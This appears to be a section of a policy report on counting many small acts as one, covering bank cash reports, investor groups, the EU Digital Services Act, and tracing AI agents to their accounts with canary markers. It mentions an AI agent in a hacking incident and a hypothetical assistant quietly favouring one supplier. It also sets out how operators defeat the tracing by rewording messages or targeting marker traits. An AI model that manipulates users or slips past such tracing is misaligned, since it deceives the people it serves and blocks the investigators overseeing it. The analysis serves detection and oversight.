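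Financial institutions filed 20.5 million reports under this counting rule in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used the government's main search portal to open only about 5.4 per cent of the reports filed between 2014 and 2023. The number of reports is high partly because the threshold has not changed since 1972. If it had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer reports each year since 2014. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the Treasury might raise the threshold, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

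A report that nobody has opened may still prove useful, because nobody knows in advance whose deposits will matter. The IRS, the US tax agency, says that in fiscal year 2025 the main subject had cash reports on file in nearly 67 per cent of its criminal investigations. This doesn't show that the reports helped, since people who run cash businesses would have reports on file anyway. Only 11.7 per cent of the investigations began with a bank filing of any kind.

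The rule against splitting did more direct harm. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined IRS investigations of suspected splitting and found that the money came from legal income in 91 per cent of the 278 cases where its source was clear (TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017)). The owners ran restaurants, jewellery shops and petrol stations. In 231 of the cases there was no tax violation either, yet the government kept $17.3 million, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2017).

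Some of these owners may still have broken the law, which also applies to legally earned money. But a shop that takes in $9,000 a day produces the same pattern as one that is hiding something, and investigators generally relied on the pattern. In 54 cases the owner gave a reasonable explanation, and in most of them the inspector general found no sign that anyone had checked it. The Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", cases that investigators could settle fast, so the 91 per cent doesn't measure how many people who split deposits are otherwise innocent. It does show that officials who treat a suspicious pattern as enough can end up pursuing mostly people who earned their money legally. In 2014 the IRS decided to pursue only cases involving illegal income, barring exceptional circumstances.

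Counting also depends on whether the bank knows who made each transaction. Some banks told GAO that they recorded this for every cash transaction. One large bank recorded it starting at $500, while three others did not record it below $10,000. A person splitting deposits would be more likely to avoid detection at one of those three. Adding up small acts requires identifying who is behind them, which means collecting information about many people whose acts never add up to anything significant.

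### Investors who act together

US securities law also counts investors who act together as one holder. An investor who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares must publicly disclose the stake and, if the aim is to influence the company, any plans for it, so that other shareholders know someone may be building up control. Three funds that act together and hold 2 per cent each must therefore report a stake of 6 per cent.

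The investors report themselves, whereas the bank reports its customer. A depositor's total also starts again from zero each morning, but shares bought two years ago still count if the investor still owns them, which makes the investor rule the better model for influence that builds up slowly.

The hard part is deciding what makes investors a group. The Securities and Exchange Commission gave guidance on this in *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023). Investors need no express agreement, but there must be at least some sign of an informal arrangement or coordination towards a common purpose, such as buying or holding the shares, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Adopts Significant Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*. Exchanging views isn't enough. Once a group exists, any shares one member buys count towards the group's stake, as Jenner & Block's *SEC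 Amends Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules* explains.

Investors can evade this test. Lawyers use the term "wolf pack" for several funds that buy shares in the same company at about the same time, each expecting the others to support a change of management. If one fund tips off the others about its coming disclosure so that they will buy, the SEC's guidance allows regulators to treat them as a group. If they all drew the same conclusion from the news, they don't have to report as a group. A stricter test would cover more wolf packs, but it would also make ordinary shareholders afraid to discuss a badly run company.

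A test of common purpose would cover a thousand fake accounts run by one operator but miss a million copies of one slightly biased model, because the copies don't coordinate.

### The EU's duty to assess systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. These risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and the companies must consider how fake accounts and automated use contribute to them. They must also take reasonable steps against the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. These duties depend on the size of the service, and the Act sets no threshold for harmful acts. The European Commission can fine the companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

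This approach can cover a campaign in which every post is harmless, because the company must assess the posts' combined effect. But the company also decides how to measure that effect. In the first assessments, published in late 2024, companies mostly went through a list of risks, rated how likely and severe each one was, described their existing measures and rated the remaining risk. Companies can remove confidential details before publication. Civil society groups that reviewed the first round complained that the reports focused more on harmful posts than on platform design, and gave outsiders too little data to check whether the measures worked.

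The complaint about data is especially serious for influence campaigns. The number of fake accounts removed measures how much enforcement the platform did. It could rise because detection improved or because there were more fakes, and it doesn't show whether the remaining accounts changed anyone's vote. The Act also doesn't cover every agent, since one that sends email or arranges meetings may never use a very large platform.

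### Tracing an agent to an account

Any rule that adds up acts needs someone to decide which acts belong to the same actor. A bank can ask for a passport, but the recipient of an agent's message sees only a name that the operator chose. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that the evidence is usually divided. The recipient knows what the agent did, and the company that runs the model knows which customer paid for it, but neither can connect the two. In the Hugging Face hacking incident, Hugging Face was investigating an attack while OpenAI was separately investigating odd behaviour in one of its own tests. Nobody learned that both investigations were about the same agent until the two were connected.

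The researchers propose planting a marker, which they call a canary, in something the agent will read:

1. An authorised investigator, such as a platform's abuse team, sends the agent a message containing a made-up reference number.
2. The agent passes the message to its model. If an AI company hosts the model, its logs record the number under the customer's account.
3. The investigator gives the company the number and the time.
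4. The company searches its logs for that short period and finds the account.

In tests where the operator did not interfere, this method recovered every reference number planted in a conversation. But an operator can easily defeat it with software that rewords each message before the model sees it, so the researchers also tried markers based on meaning. The investigator secretly picks five traits, such as moods or habits of speech, from a list of about thirty and works them into the messages. The company then uses a classifier to find sessions that contain at least three or four of the five.

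| Setting | Marked sessions found | After the operator rewords everything | After the operator targets every trait on the list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 97% | 96% | 94% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96% | 83% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96% | 93% | 71% | 3.6% |

In conversations, which matter most for influence campaigns, a well-informed operator defeated the method four times in five. Using nine traits instead of five raised recovery under the same attack to 85 per cent. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages, which would make it harder for the agent to reply sensibly. An operator who doesn't know which traits the investigator picked could instead ignore every message that seems to contain enough of them, but in one test that meant discarding 84 per cent of ordinary conversations.

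The low base rate is a problem here too. If 10,000 conversations were under way during the search period, the company would match about 150 innocent ones along with the right one. A stricter setting cut the false-match rate to 0.2 per cent, or 20 conversations, but found only 79 per cent of marked ones. Repeating the original test with new traits should help more. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, only about two innocent customers would match both times. Chocron and colleagues present the result as a shortlist for the company to review, and it supports little more than that. Their conversations were synthetic, so the error rates on real ones could differ.

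The method can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computers, as the operators of the Iranian and Chinese campaigns did. It can also miss that several accounts belong to one person. Banks have the same difficulty with businesses that share an owner. Under the Treasury's guidance, FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), banks normally count such businesses separately, but combine them if they aren't independent, for example if they share staff and premises or one keeps paying the other's bills. AI companies could look for similar signs, such as a shared payment card.

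### Limits on how many people an agent can contact

Suppose a platform lets each account contact 100 new people a day, and an operator has 1,000 working accounts, the number IntelEye's co-founder said his company had. Suppose also that each contact reaches someone new and has the 0.4-percentage-point effect used in the earlier example.

| | Limit of 100 a day per account | Limit of 1,000 a day per owner |
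|---|---|---|
| People contacted in a day | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| People contacted in 30 days | 3 million | 30,000 |
| People moved | 12,000 | 120 |

Under the limit per account, the operator can reach more people by buying more accounts, without any account exceeding it. Under the limit per owner, extra accounts don't raise the total number of contacts, so the operator would have to find extra owners. Ten people willing to lend their names would raise the total to 10,000 contacts a day. To stop that, the platform would need something like the securities rule on groups.

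A strict limit would also stop a hospital from reminding 100,000 patients about a vaccine. The banking and securities rules avoid this problem by requiring a report above the threshold instead of banning the activity. A platform could similarly require owners who contact more than 1,000 people a day to give their real name and the purpose of the messages. Most would be businesses and charities with legitimate purposes, and the platform would need a way to avoid collecting millions of reports that nobody reads.

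A limit on the number of people contacted helps only against messages sent to many people. The student who apparently submitted 7.7 million net neutrality comments sent them all to one agency, which would have counted as one contact. To catch this, a platform or agency would also have to count messages per recipient. The hypothetical meeting assistant that favoured supplier A dealt with eleven managers, too few to exceed any sensible limit.

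### Withholding suggestions from 1 per cent of users

A company that runs an AI assistant can measure the assistant's aggregate effect directly. It randomly picks 1 per cent of users as a holdout group, turns off the assistant's suggestions for them, and later compares what the two groups did. Because users are assigned to the groups at random, any difference too large to be due to chance comes from the suggestions. Facebook's voting trial used this design.

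The size of the holdout group needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is roughly:

holdout group = 7.85 × p × (1 − p) × (1 + 1/99) ÷ e²

Here p is the share of people who would act anyway, e is the effect, and 1/99 is the ratio of the holdout group to the rest of the users. To detect an effect of 0.4 percentage points (0.004) when p is 0.5, the company needs about 124,000 people in the holdout group, and so about 12.4 million users in total. The two equal groups calculated earlier need only about 490,000 people in total, but half of them would lose the suggestions. Facebook's matched control group was about half the required 124,000.

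A company whose assistant has 100 million users could detect an effect of about 0.14 points. A smaller company could adjust for each person's past behaviour, as the researchers did in Facebook's 2012 trial. If past behaviour explains half of the variation in present behaviour, the adjustment halves the number of people needed.

The comparison has to measure a specific outcome. A company that checks only whether users are satisfied won't discover that they have started buying from supplier A. If it checks 100 outcomes at the usual significance level, about five will look like effects by chance. A stricter level would guard against this but would require about 2.4 times as many people.

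People in the holdout group hear about the suggestions from colleagues who still get them, which makes the effect look too small. The company could turn off suggestions for whole workplaces instead. But people who work together behave alike, so each person adds less information. With 50 people per workplace and a correlation of 0.02 between coworkers, the company would need about twice as many people to measure the effect as precisely.

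Even a clear difference doesn't prove bias, because people with suggestions may choose supplier A more often if A is the better choice and the assistant helped them notice. To test for bias, the company could give some users a version that picks at random between equally good options, then compare their choices with everyone else's.

The ethical objections depend on what the company withholds and what it measures. Turning off restaurant suggestions does little harm, while turning off medication reminders could hurt people. Most users will not have meaningfully agreed to take part in an experiment. Measuring effects on votes or political opinions also requires sensitive data, and the company would learn from the results how to influence voters. That last objection is the hardest to answer, because even if an outside body held the outcome data and published only the results, the company would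 still read them.

On the other hand, a company that launches suggestions for everyone at once also changes the behaviour of millions of people without asking them, and it loses the best way to measure the change. For most kinds of suggestion, a small holdout group with a published plan seems easier to defend than no measurement.

Only someone who controls the messages can run a holdout test. The operator of a hidden campaign could run one but would be unlikely to publish the results. A platform that had found the campaign could hide the posts from half of its users and compare the two groups, but it would be knowingly showing the posts to the other half.

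### Whether developers have a duty to look

Few companies will look for harm that they would then have to fix. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers of AI assistants owe it to their users to look for such harm. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has undertaken to act in another person's interests and has discretion over things that matter greatly to that person. Lange argues that a developer takes on this role by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and encourages long-term reliance. The developer controls how the assistant behaves and can change it, and users can't check whether it serves their interests.

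A fiduciary has a duty of care, which includes finding out what competent judgment requires. A user who reads one reply at a time can't notice a drift that takes months, but the developer can see it in the combined data. A developer who could detect such a pattern and doesn't look therefore breaches this duty, even if the harm was not preventable. Lange proposes four measures: monitoring across the whole user population, thresholds sensitive to gradual drift as well as sudden failures, written plans for responding to what the monitoring finds, and independent review.

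Lange offers the review as an answer to the objection that monitoring costs too much. The law requires only reasonable inquiry, but developers shouldn't decide for themselves what is reasonable. Reviewers with no commercial ties to the developer would examine its monitoring systems and cost estimates, and could publish their findings. Another objection is that users accepted the terms of service. Lange replies that the developer's obligations grow with the reliance it has encouraged, whatever users agreed to at the start.

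Privacy complicates a developer's duty to know about harm. A developer could build a system that keeps the developer from seeing conversations and say that this protects users. Lange accepts such a design if privacy is the real reason, but not if the aim is to avoid knowing about harm. In practice the two designs could be identical, and a company can give whichever reason sounds better. Lange also concedes that a duty to know gives developers more power over users, because it requires developers to observe them more closely.

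The argument is persuasive for companion apps and for assistants that people use for months. It supports a duty to look for patterns, but establishing what caused them often requires a holdout group as well as logs.

The duty of care helps people targeted by a campaign much less. Lange derives it from the relationship between a developer and its users, and leaves out models that people run on their own computers. A voter who gets an agent's message, or an official who reads its comments, has no such relationship with the developer. Lange allows developers to change an assistant to protect third parties or prevent abuse, but the duty doesn't require developers to find out how their users' agents affect other people.
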